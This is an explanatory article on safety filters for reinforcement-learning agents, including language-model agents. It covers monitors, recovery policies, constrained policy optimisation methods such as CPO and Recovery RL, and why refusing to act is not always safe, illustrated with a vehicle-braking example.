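# Training safety filters for AI agents with reinforcement learning: recovery policies and the cost of constraint violations

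## What is a safety filter, and why is refusing to act not always safe?

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that would make a failure unavoidable. It needs only the proposed action and the current situation, so it can supervise a human pilot, a simple controller or a neural network. The idea comes from control engineering, and versions of it run on aircraft, cars and walking robots. Researchers are now adapting it to AI agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

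*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which had been on the jets for less than two years, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

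Besides detecting the danger, the system needed a manoeuvre that would end it. It had to start that manoeuvre while the aircraft was still high enough to recover.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good rule of behaviour by trial and error. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, full enough to predict what each action will do. An *action* is one of the things the agent can do there. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. After each action the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The agent's goal is to make the *return* as large as possible, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

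return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

The *value function* V(s) gives the return that an agent can expect from state s. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) gives the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An agent that knows the best achievable Q-values can act optimally by taking the action with the highest one. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes a large branch of reinforcement learning as the search for the best value function from data. Q-learning, a standard method, starts from arbitrary guesses. The agent tries action a in state s, observes the reward r and the new state s′, and moves its guess for Q(s, a) slightly towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value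 of the best next action. In small problems, the guesses converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state enough times. In large problems, a neural network estimates the Q-values.

### A vehicle and a wall

Suppose a vehicle is d metres from a wall and moves towards it at v metres per step, where d and v are whole numbers. On each step, it brakes (v falls by 1, but never below 0), holds its speed, or accelerates (v rises by 1). It then moves v metres at the new speed. It crashes if d falls below 0, but stopping at d = 0 does no harm.

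Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it covers before it hits the wall, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and starts at d = 3, v = 3. If it brakes all the way, it covers 2 metres and then 1, for a return of 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. If it holds its speed, it covers all 3 metres in the first step, for a return of 3, and crashes through the wall in the next. The best *task policy*, the agent's ordinary rule for choosing actions to pursue its task, therefore crashes the vehicle to gain a tenth of a point. The agent has learned correctly from a reward that counts metres and includes no penalty for crashing.

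The *failure set* is the set of states that the vehicle must never enter, here all those with d below 0. Forbidding only the actions that lead directly into this set is not enough, because the vehicle may already be moving too fast to stay out of it. At d = 0, v = 3, for example, the vehicle has not crashed, but the most it can do is brake to speed 2 and move 2 metres, which puts it 2 metres into the wall. This is an *unrecoverable state*, which is not yet a failure but from which every course of action ends in one. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has hit nothing but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

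What the vehicle has to stay inside is the *safe set*, all the states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. The mathematical literature also calls it the viability kernel. For this vehicle a little arithmetic gives the whole set. Full braking from speed v covers

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = v(v − 1)/2 metres.

If d is at least that much, the vehicle can stop in time. If d is less, no cleverer policy will help. Speed falls by at most 1 per step, so after k steps it is at least v − k whatever the agent does, and no policy covers less ground than full braking. A state is therefore safe exactly when

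d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

Speeds of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 require 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 metres. Doubling the speed from 3 to 6 multiplies the required distance by five.

Nearly the same formula applies to real vehicles. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) works out the continuous-time version: a car at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. A car travelling at 6 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second each second needs 3.6 metres. The toy vehicle needs slightly less than v²/2 only because it brakes before it moves.

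At d = 3, v = 3, the vehicle has exactly the distance it needs to stop. If it brakes, it arrives at d = 1, v = 2, where it needs 1 metre and has 1. It brakes again to reach d = 0, v = 1, and then once more to stop. If it instead holds its speed at the first step, it arrives at d = 0, v = 3, where it needs 3 metres and has none. That choice makes the crash unavoidable one step before it happens, with no visible sign at the time.

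### Monitor, recovery policy and intervention rule

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, define a safety filter as having three parts. The *monitor* scores a proposed action as safe or unsafe. The *recovery policy*, also called a fallback or backup policy, chooses actions only to avoid failure, ignoring the task. The *intervention rule* lets a proposed action through if it passes the monitor's check, and otherwise replaces it with one that does, typically the recovery policy's action.

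The vehicle's recovery policy is to brake. The monitor computes where the proposed action would put the vehicle and checks that state against the formula. An action that results in speed w moves the vehicle w metres, so the action passes when d − w ≥ w(w − 1)/2, or equivalently d ≥ w(w + 1)/2. At speed 3, d must be at least 3 metres to brake, 6 metres to hold speed and 10 metres to accelerate.

A monitor can also work without a formula. It can simulate the proposed action, followed by the recovery policy until the vehicle is at rest, and reject the action if d falls below zero. For example, if the vehicle holds its speed at d = 3, v = 3 and then brakes, the simulated distance goes from 3 metres to 0 to −2, so the monitor rejects the action. Hobbs and colleagues recommend this approach for complicated systems, where nobody can write down the safe set, but they warn that longer simulations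 are more sensitive to errors. Reinforcement learning can instead estimate the monitor's scores from experience.

The vehicle starts in the safe set, and the filter only allows actions that keep it there, so by induction, braking can still keep it safe from every state it reaches. The recovery policy may never run, but as Hsu and colleagues put it, the filter preserves the option to use it later.

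That argument depends on two conditions. The vehicle has to start somewhere safe, because at d = 0, v = 3 the filter has no useful action to substitute. The monitor's assumptions about the brakes also have to be correct, and on ice the formula is false. Hsu and colleagues point out that the guarantee always comes with stated operating conditions and covers only the class of failures that the designer specified, in response to the common complaint that such methods promise absolute safety.

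A filter that brakes on every step prevents all collisions, but the vehicle never gets anywhere. Hsu and colleagues make the same point about a robot that avoids collisions by never moving. A more useful target is the *least restrictive* filter, which *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines by two conditions. From any state in the safe set, the filter must output an action that keeps the system in the safe set, whatever action it receives. If the received action would already do so, the filter must leave it unchanged.

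That definition determines when the filter must intervene but leaves some choice about the replacement action. At d = 6, v = 3, the filter must reject acceleration but can replace it with either holding or braking. A filter that switches to the recovery policy will brake, while one that chooses the safe action closest to the original proposal will hold.

For example, the vehicle could start at d = 8, v = 3, with a task policy that always holds its speed and a filter that brakes whenever a check fails.

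| Step | State before | Distance that holding requires | What the filter does | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d = 8, v = 3 | 6 | lets it through | d = 5, v = 3 |
| 2 | d = 5, v = 3 | 6 | brakes | d = 3, v = 2 |
| 3 | d = 3, v = 2 | 3 | lets it through | d = 1, v = 2 |
| 4 | d = 1, v = 2 | 3 | brakes | d = 0, v = 1 |
| 5 | d = 0, v = 1 | 1 | brakes | d = 0, v = 0 |

Hess and colleagues simulate a car that starts 8 metres from a wall at 6 metres per second, with a controller that never brakes. A switching filter does nothing until the car reaches the edge of the safe set, then brakes at full force. The car stops at the wall, but the ride is jerky because the filter repeatedly intervenes and lets go, which engineers call chattering. Hess and colleagues compare this filter with a smoother one that brakes earlier and more gently, which gives the controller less freedom but makes the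 ride better.

The freedom a filter can allow also depends on its recovery policy. Suppose the policy keeps the current speed v for one step before it starts to brake. It then needs v extra metres to stop, so at speed 3 the required distance rises from 3 metres to 6. The filter is still safe, but it has to intervene sooner and more often. Bajcsy and Fisac make the general point that a filter built on a poor recovery policy confines the system to a smaller region than necessary.

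Unnecessary interventions can make a filter useless if they lead people to switch it off. The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Test pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these runs, the designers concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic pull-up a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

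### Why refusing is also an action

Most safety mechanisms for language models, usually called *guardrails*, are classifiers. They label a piece of text or a proposed action as acceptable or unacceptable, and the system refuses if it is unacceptable. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) object that the classifier judges only the content of an action or its immediate result, and that refusing may itself do damage.

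We can see both problems in the vehicle by comparing a filter at d = 3, v = 3 with a classifier that blocks an action only if the next state is a crash.

| Proposed action | State after the step | Next-step classifier | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | d = 1, v = 2 | allows | allows |
| Hold | d = 0, v = 3 | allows | brakes instead |
| Accelerate | d = −1, v = 4 (crash) | blocks | brakes instead |

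The classifier is correct by its own standard, because holding speed does not cause a crash on the next step. One step later, it will correctly block all three actions, and the vehicle will crash anyway. More training data of the same kind would not fix this, because the labels mark only actions that cause an immediate crash, when they should also mark actions that make a later crash unavoidable. A classifier that reads only the content of the command would be even less reliable, because the words "hold speed" are the same at 3 metres as at 300.

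In the bottom row, the classifier does catch the danger. It blocks the acceleration, and the agent issues no command. A moving vehicle without a new command holds its speed, which is fatal at d = 3, v = 3. The detection was correct and in time, but the vehicle still crashes because it received no command to brake.

Refusing to act is safe exactly when doing nothing leads to a state in the safe set. For the vehicle, this requires d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, which is stricter than the condition for its current state to be safe. The requirement always holds when the vehicle is stopped (v = 0). Many familiar refusals resemble this case because they change nothing, such as when a chatbot declines to explain how to build a bomb.

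For many machines, stopping is a reasonable default, as opposed to merely sending no command. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles, and aircraft that can take off vertically, can often come to rest somewhere safe. But stopping is itself a recovery policy. The toy vehicle has to brake for several steps to stop, so its monitor must intervene while there is still enough room. Some machines cannot stop at all. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its safe fallback may be to circle in clear air, and a spacecraft's may be to stay in an orbit.

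In a driving simulation, Pandya and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. Its only response was to stop. It had the lowest failure rate of the guardrails they compared, but only because the simulation ended when it flagged danger, which cannot happen on a real road. Its success rate was no higher than that of the unguarded agents. Pairing the classifier with a separate recovery policy did not substantially improve success, because the classifier often flagged danger too late for the policy to prevent a failure.

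A different, more familiar complaint about refusals is that they withhold help. Anthropic tells its Claude models in their published constitution that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe. That concerns the good an assistant fails to do. The vehicle's problem is narrower. It is already moving, and without corrective action its situation gets worse, whether or not anyone values the trip.

### From control engineering to language-model agents

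For a language-model agent, the state includes the conversation so far and whatever the agent can affect, such as a bank balance, files or a shopping cart. An action is a message or a software command. The failure set might contain every state in which the user's account is overdrawn.

Bajcsy and Fisac extend the idea from cars to conversations with the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot suggests taking a bowl. A content classifier would have no reason to flag this suggestion, and it causes no immediate harm. A few messages later, the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that looked far enough ahead would have kept the chatbot's suggestion and only specified that the bowl should be microwave-safe.

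Conversations are harder to keep safe than movement near a wall because the wall stays where it is, while the child in the example might do any number of things. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore count a state as safe only if the AI system has a policy that avoids failure for every human response in a set the designer considers plausible. If that set includes every conceivable reckless act, the filter will hardly let the assistant do anything. If it is too narrow, the guarantee does not cover what people actually do.

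Refusing to act can be unsafe for an AI agent, just as it can be on the road. In one test environment that Pandya and colleagues built, an agent has a limited number of steps to edit a shopping cart before checkout. If the cart is already over budget and the agent declines to change it, the agent overspends.

In 2024, Bajcsy and Fisac knew of safety filters only for physical systems, whose states are short lists of quantities such as position and speed. A year later, Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one for language-model agents. The definitions from the vehicle example apply almost unchanged. But no one can derive a formula for conversations like the one for a vehicle's stopping distance, so both the monitor and the recovery policy have to be learned from data.

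## What does constrained policy optimisation do, and why does it not yield a filter by itself?

Constrained policy optimisation trains a single policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost within a budget. This is the usual approach to safety in reinforcement learning. It provides a way to train a policy to avoid cost and a learned estimate of future cost, both of which a filter needs. But because the budget applies to average cost, a policy can stay within it and still sometimes crash.

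The formal setting is a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions and rewards, as in the vehicle example, plus the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. The constrained version, which Eitan Altman treated at length in a 1999 book, adds a *cost signal*, a number that marks how unsafe each step is, and a *budget* B. The problem is then to

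maximise J(π) = average return

subject to J_C(π) = average of (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …) ≤ B.

The averages run over everything that chance can change: the starting state, the policy's own random choices and the world's response.

For the vehicle at d = 3, v = 3, braking earns 2.9, while holding speed earns 3 but ends in a crash. If a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and costs are undiscounted, then J_C is the probability of a crash. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy holds speed with probability 0.1 and brakes otherwise, for an average return of 2.91. No policy within this budget can do better, because every run without a crash earns 2.9 and a crash adds at most 0.1. The optimal policy therefore crashes in one run in ten, and its average return is only 0.01 higher than that of always braking.

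### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a price. The agent maximises J(π) − λJ_C(π), where the *multiplier* λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the multiplier rises if the policy was over budget and falls if it was under:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − B)),

where α sets the speed of adjustment.

Suppose that α is 0.05 and that the vehicle finds the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier before each update. The multiplier starts at 0, so the vehicle crashes on every run. Its cost exceeds the budget by 0.9, and the multiplier rises to 0.045, 0.09 and then 0.135. The penalty for a crash now exceeds the 0.1 it gains, so the vehicle brakes on every run. Its cost is then 0.1 under budget, so the multiplier falls by 0.005 per update until it drops below 0.1 and the vehicle crashes again. This cycle then repeats every ten updates.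 The average cost over each cycle equals the budget exactly, but one policy in ten crashes on every run.

Real learners change more gradually but swing in a similar way. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) attributes the swings to a lag in the multiplier, which is still small when the policy becomes dangerous and still large after the danger has passed.

### One update of CPO

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep every policy during training close to the cost budget, since a factory robot can injure people while it is still learning. CPO changes the policy in small steps and predicts the cost of each step before taking it.

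Suppose the vehicle currently holds its speed with probability 0.02. CPO runs this policy many times and estimates two *advantages* for each action. The reward advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much more reward an action brings than the policy's average in that state. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) does the same for cost. The policy's average cost is 0.02, so holding has a cost advantage of 0.98 and braking has one of −0.02. Holding has a reward advantage of 0.098, so CPO can increase the expected reward by making holding more likely.

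How much more depends on the predicted cost of the new policy π, which CPO computes from the old policy π_k:

J_C(π_k) + (1/(1 − γ)) × average of A_C(s, a) ≤ B.

The average takes its states from the old policy's runs and its actions from the new policy. The factor 1/(1 − γ) converts an average per step into a total per run. The undiscounted vehicle example doesn't need this conversion because only one decision matters. If the new policy holds with probability p, the predicted cost is 0.02 + 0.98p − 0.02(1 − p), which equals p, the correct answer. In longer tasks, a new policy also reaches new states, and the prediction gets worse as the policy changes more.

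CPO therefore limits each change to a *trust region*. It measures how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones, using the KL divergence, and keeps the average difference below a small number δ. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01. With that limit, the vehicle's probability of holding rises from 0.02 to about 0.043 in the first update and 0.075 in the second. The third update stops at 0.1, because a higher probability would violate the cost constraint. CPO has made a crash five times as likely. It is designed to do this, because keeping the cost below its limit would mean giving up reward.

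A neural network has thousands of parameters, and CPO cannot solve the problem exactly for all of them. It approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the parameter change x, and the KL divergence as a quadratic one:

maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the directions in which reward and cost rise fastest, c is the amount by which the current policy exceeds its budget (negative if it is under), and the matrix H describes how strongly each parameter change alters the action probabilities. The trust region is an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost constraint cuts off part of it along a flat plane. CPO takes the best step within the remaining region. CPO also uses a multiplier for the cost, but it computes the multiplier afresh at each update, so the multiplier cannot lag behind.

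Because the approximations may be inaccurate, CPO then runs a *line search*, which shortens the proposed step until the estimated cost and KL divergence are both within their limits.

Sometimes the policy is so far over budget that no step inside the ellipsoid can bring it back. CPO then ignores reward and takes the largest allowed step in the direction that reduces cost fastest. Achiam and colleagues call the result a recovery policy. Unlike a filter's recovery policy, which acts during a run, this recovery step changes the network's parameters between batches of runs, so it can't help a vehicle that is about to hit the wall.

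Achiam and colleagues also prove a limit on how far one update can overshoot:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ B + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)².

ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With the CPO paper's own settings of γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of ε is about 5,600. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200, so the bound is uninformative once ε passes about 0.035. The bound also holds only for the exact update, whereas the practical algorithm uses estimates. For both reasons, the evidence for CPO has to come mostly from experiments.

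The 2017 experiments used simulated robots (a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid). In one task, the robots earned reward for running in a wide circle, but the safe zone was narrower than the circle. In another, they collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept the cost near its limit in every case, and almost exactly at the limit in the simplest ones. The Lagrangian method usually ended training within the limit but did not stay there throughout. On the ant's circle task, it looked safe until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and its cost rose sharply. Fixed penalties did worse. With a weight of 1 on cost, the ant's costs were enormous, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

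### Newer methods and the CRAX benchmark

CPO's costs still swing around the budget. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) attributes this to noisy estimates of the cost advantage, and to the constraint affecting an update only when the policy is already close to the budget. The paper's method, C-TRPO, builds the budget into the trust region. It adds a term to the KL divergence that grows as the predicted cost approaches the budget and is infinite beyond it, so the trust region shrinks on the side nearest the budget and the policy tends to move along the limit instead of straight at it. If the policy still goes over budget, C-TRPO minimises cost alone until the cost has fallen to 80% of the budget. On eight simulated tasks, C-TRPO's final policies earned competitive rewards and, unlike CPO's, were within budget overall.

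CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, instead improves the Lagrangian approach by adding a correction that applies only while the policy is over budget. The size of the correction depends on how steeply cost changes with the parameters. If the policy is over by 5 and each unit of parameter change removes 1 unit of cost, the full correction is a step of length 5. If each unit removes 10, a step of 0.5 is enough, and a longer one would overshoot. In a comparison of twelve methods on nine tasks, CSPO had the highest reward within budget on all four navigation tasks. On one running task, it scored 2,008, while FOCOPS, an older method, scored 2,871. In the same comparison, C-TRPO went over its budget of 25 on three of the four navigation tasks, with average costs between 28 and 35.

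In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, though without CPO, C-TRPO or CSPO. They trained seven safe methods and one ordinary method, PPO, on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, for 500 million steps per run. A method won a task if it earned the highest reward among the methods with an average cost below 25.

| Method | How it treats cost | Wins out of 24 | Tasks within budget |
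|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | learns a multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | raises a penalty while over budget | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | limits expected cost within a trust region | 6 | 83% |
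| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |

No method is best on every measure. PPOLag, the plain Lagrangian method, stays within the budget most reliably but gets little reward, while P3O ranks first most often but exceeds the budget on more than a quarter of tasks. The final scores also don't show violations during training. On a task with a speed limit for a humanoid, P3O's cost during training exceeded the budget by more than 100% on average, although its final policy stayed within it.

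Tomilin and colleagues also found that with five training runs, the 95% confidence interval around a method's average score was still about ±22%, averaged over their tasks. The C-TRPO and CSPO comparisons used five runs per task, so their smaller differences may well be noise.

### Why an average budget permits failures

In CRAX, a policy counts as safe if its average cost over 128 test runs is below 25. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example of a policy that meets the same limit even though one run in ten costs 100. If the other nine cost 10 each, the average is 19.

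Even an optimal policy can have this problem, so imperfect training is not the only cause. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes an agent that can go left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If average damage per run is limited to 5, one optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. One run in six then ends with no damage, and about one in six ends with 10 or more units. An agent that always goes left five times and then stops earns the same average reward and never causes more than 5 units of damage.

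When the cost is a catastrophe, a budget above zero is uncomfortable because it permits some catastrophes. If a company runs 10,000 driverless trips a day with a budget of 0.001 crashes per trip, ten crashes a day satisfy the constraint. In the apples-and-bombs task, Achiam and colleagues set the budget at 0.1 and the cost of a bomb at 1, so a policy could hit a bomb in about one run in ten and still comply.

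The average can also hide where the failures happen. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet its budget by never violating in easy scenarios and violating often in a hard one. If 5% of trips are on ice, a policy that crashes on every icy trip and on no others meets a budget of 0.05. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) objects that the usual constraint applies only from the starting state. A policy can therefore still count as compliant after reaching a state where the expected future cost is unacceptable, but a filter has to judge the state the vehicle is in now.

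One remedy is to limit the probability of an expensive run. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this with Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution of costs with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

probability that the cost reaches ℓ ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), if μ < ℓ.

To get the right-hand side down to 2%, the mean must be seven standard deviations below the limit. If the limit is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, the average cost can be at most 30. On two of their three tasks, the limit was typically five or six standard deviations above the mean, and the policies exceeded it in roughly 0.2% and 1% of runs. If costs followed a bell curve, even a five-sigma margin would be exceeded in less than one run in a million.

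Their method, Canary, kept the average violation rate below 2% on all three tasks, while a version of CPO adapted to the same goal had rates of 3% to 6%. Keeping violations this low greatly reduced reward. A simulated ant with a limited battery scored 81 with Canary, 203 with CPO and 1,321 with no constraint. Tangri and Calliess also warn that Canary's estimates are stable only if costs are frequent, which is true of battery use but not of rare crashes.

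A well-chosen cost can also make an ordinary average constraint limit the probability of failure. Following *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), we could give each unsafe step in a run of 100 steps a cost of 0.9999, give each safe step a cost of −0.0001, and require an average total of at most 0. The total equals the number of unsafe steps minus 0.01, so the average number of unsafe steps can be at most 0.01. The probability of at least one unsafe step can be no higher than that, so the constraint guarantees a low failure rate but still allows up to one run in a hundred to fail. Discounting weakens this guarantee slightly.

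If costs are never negative, setting the budget to zero requires a run to have no cost with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists constraints that must hold with probability 1 as a separate and stricter problem. The algorithms above are poorly suited to a zero budget. C-TRPO needs some room between the current cost and the budget, and the theory behind CSPO assumes that some policy is strictly under budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero.

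Rare failures are also hard to find in samples. In the apples-and-bombs task, CPO used batches of 50,000 steps, or about 3,300 runs. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs would be absent from about seven in ten such batches, and CPO would then estimate that the policy is perfectly safe.

Even a constrained policy that never failed would not be a filter, because it chooses its own actions and has no procedure for checking another agent's. The F-16's collision-avoidance system can supervise any pilot, but a constrained policy would have to replace the pilot and be retrained whenever the task changed. The same parameters encode both how to earn reward and how to stay safe, so nobody can extract the safety part and attach it to another agent.

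*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does add a run-time check to a policy with a budget. The check replaces an action if its immediate cost exceeds a threshold based on the remaining budget and time. If the cost marked only crashes, the check would make the same mistake as the next-step classifier and let the vehicle hold its speed at d = 3, v = 3.

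*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls average budgets insufficient where a single violation can be catastrophic, as in collision avoidance. But it also notes that filters built on the safe set generally need a model of the system or some states already known to be safe. CPO needs neither, which helps explain why average budgets are popular.

### What a filter can reuse

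The recovery policy is the easier part to obtain. When the policy is too far over its cost budget, CPO ignores reward and updates the policy only to reduce cost. Using only this kind of update throughout training produces a policy trained solely to avoid cost, so the vehicle learns to brake whenever it has to. This training involves no cost budget and no multiplier to adjust.

The monitor can use the *cost critic*, the network that estimates Q_C(s, a), the Q-function for cost instead of reward. Constrained methods already train cost critics to compute cost advantages. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, γ is 0.9 and the agent brakes fully after the action being scored. At d = 3, v = 3, a perfect critic gives braking a score of 0, holding a score of 0.9 (the crash comes one step later) and acceleration a score of 1. A monitor that rejects every action with a score above 0.5 makes the same decisions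 as the stopping-distance formula.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) gives conditions under which this works more generally. With a suitable cost function, every state with a low enough expected total cost is in the safe set, so a threshold on that total can replace the set.

A critic used in a filter has to evaluate the braking policy, though. If it evaluates a task policy that always holds its speed, then at d = 8, v = 3 it gives holding a score of 0.81, because that policy will hit the wall on its third step. A critic for the braking policy gives the same action a score of 0, because there is still enough room to stop. A filter with the first critic would intervene much too early. CPO's own critic has this defect because it evaluates a policy that is also trained to earn reward. Achiam and colleagues also trained a small network to predict whether the robot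 would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and this network has the same defect. They added its predictions to the cost during training and never used them to block an action.

The threshold must also account for discounting, which shrinks the score of a distant crash even when the crash is already unavoidable. At γ = 0.9, a certain crash on the 30th step scores only 0.047. The critic also can learn to recognise danger only from data that contain it. A policy that has learned to stay within a small budget rarely goes near the edge of the safe set, so its runs contain few examples of the states where the filter will have to decide.

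## How does a learned recovery policy take over from the task policy?

Recovery RL trains both halves of a filter, a safety critic that acts as the monitor and a recovery policy. The task policy keeps control until the critic scores its proposed action as too risky, and then the recovery policy acts instead. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (*Recovery RL*, 2020) designed the algorithm for robots that have to learn new tasks without too many accidents. One of their examples is a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot tips the carton over, somebody has to clean up before it can continue.

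Unlike the constrained methods, Recovery RL trains separate policies for reward and safety, so it needs no multiplier to balance the two.

### The safety critic

The safety critic is a cost critic for which a violation costs 1 and everything else costs 0, so its score estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. It learns from recorded steps, each of which consists of a state s, an action a, the next state s′ and the cost c of being in s. Each update moves the score Q_risk(s, a) towards

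c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · average of Q_risk(s′, a′),

where the average runs over the actions a′ that the agent might take next. Q-learning would use the best next action here, but the safety critic uses the agent's likely one. The factor (1 − c) stops the sum at the first violation, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the critic starts with a score of 0 everywhere, γ_risk is 0.9, and the vehicle holds its speed at d = 3, v = 3. It reaches d = 0, v = 3 and then crashes. If each update moves the score all the way to its target, the first gives the crashed state a score of 1. The second gives 0.9 to the action at d = 0, and the third gives 0.81 to holding at d = 3. After three updates, the warning has reached the last point at which the vehicle could still have stopped. (These scores are lower by a factor of 0.9 than those in the previous section, because the cost now belongs to the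 crashed state and no longer to the step that leads there.)

Recovery RL begins with recorded violations so that the critic has examples to learn from. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random points and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper must lift a red block without toppling any others, they steered the gripper towards the block and added random noise when it got close. Of the 20,000 steps they recorded this way, 363 contained a violation. The recordings don't need to include successful attempts at the task. The critic and the recovery policy train on them before the task policy starts, and both keep learning afterwards.

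### Switching between policies

On each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the action's score is at most a threshold ε_risk, the agent executes it. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. For example, at d = 3, v = 3, holding the vehicle's speed scores 0.81, which exceeds a threshold of 0.3, so the recovery policy brakes instead. The task policy proposes another action on the next step and regains control as soon as a proposed action scores at or below the threshold.

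The threshold determines how much risk the agent takes. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a simulated agent that could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a long way round. With a threshold of 0.2 it took the bridge, and with 0.05 it took the long way. Thananjeyan and colleagues used thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35. Their discount factors were between 0.5 and 0.85, so violations more than a few steps away hardly affected the score.

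Recovery RL has two versions of the recovery policy. The model-free version is a neural network that outputs an action and is trained to lower the critic's score. If the critic wrongly gives a dangerous action a low score, this policy will learn to choose it. The model-based version also learns to predict the next state. On each step, it simulates many sequences of actions, adds up the critic's scores over the next 5 to 15 steps, and executes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total. It then plans again from the new state.

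A filter can also use a safety critic without a recovery policy. SQRL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, samples several actions from the task policy, discards those the critic scores above the threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. While a simulated four-legged robot was learning to run faster, SQRL kept its falls to around 5%, and an unconstrained learner fell about three times as often.

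This approach is weak because all the candidates come from the task policy. Suppose that at d = 3, v = 3 the task policy brakes only 1% of the time. A hundred samples then have a 63% chance of including braking. If they don't, the least risky candidate is to hold speed, and the vehicle will crash. A recovery policy that has learned to brake doesn't depend on the task policy happening to sample braking.

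Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold, but they assume that every non-failure state has an action that can lead to another non-failure state. That assumption rules out unrecoverable states such as d = 0, v = 3.

### Relabelling

When the recovery policy takes over, the agent executes an action that the task policy didn't propose, which causes a problem for the task policy's training. Suppose the task policy proposes to hold its speed at d = 3, v = 3, because it estimates a return of 3, and the recovery policy brakes instead. The vehicle covers 2 metres and reaches d = 1, v = 2. If the agent records this step with the executed action, the task policy updates its estimated return for braking. Its estimate for holding never changes because the filter always blocks that action, so the task policy keeps proposing to hold.

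Recovery RL instead records the step under the proposed action, as if holding had earned 2 points and led to d = 1, v = 2. The estimate for holding then falls to 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, the same as for braking. In effect, the task policy learns in a world where a dangerous action has the same result as the recovery action. The critic and the recovery policy still train on the executed action because they need to learn what braking does.

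The relabelled estimates are correct only while the filter is running. Holding and braking are now both estimated at 2.9, so the task policy does not favor braking. If someone switched the filter off, the agent might well hold its speed and crash.

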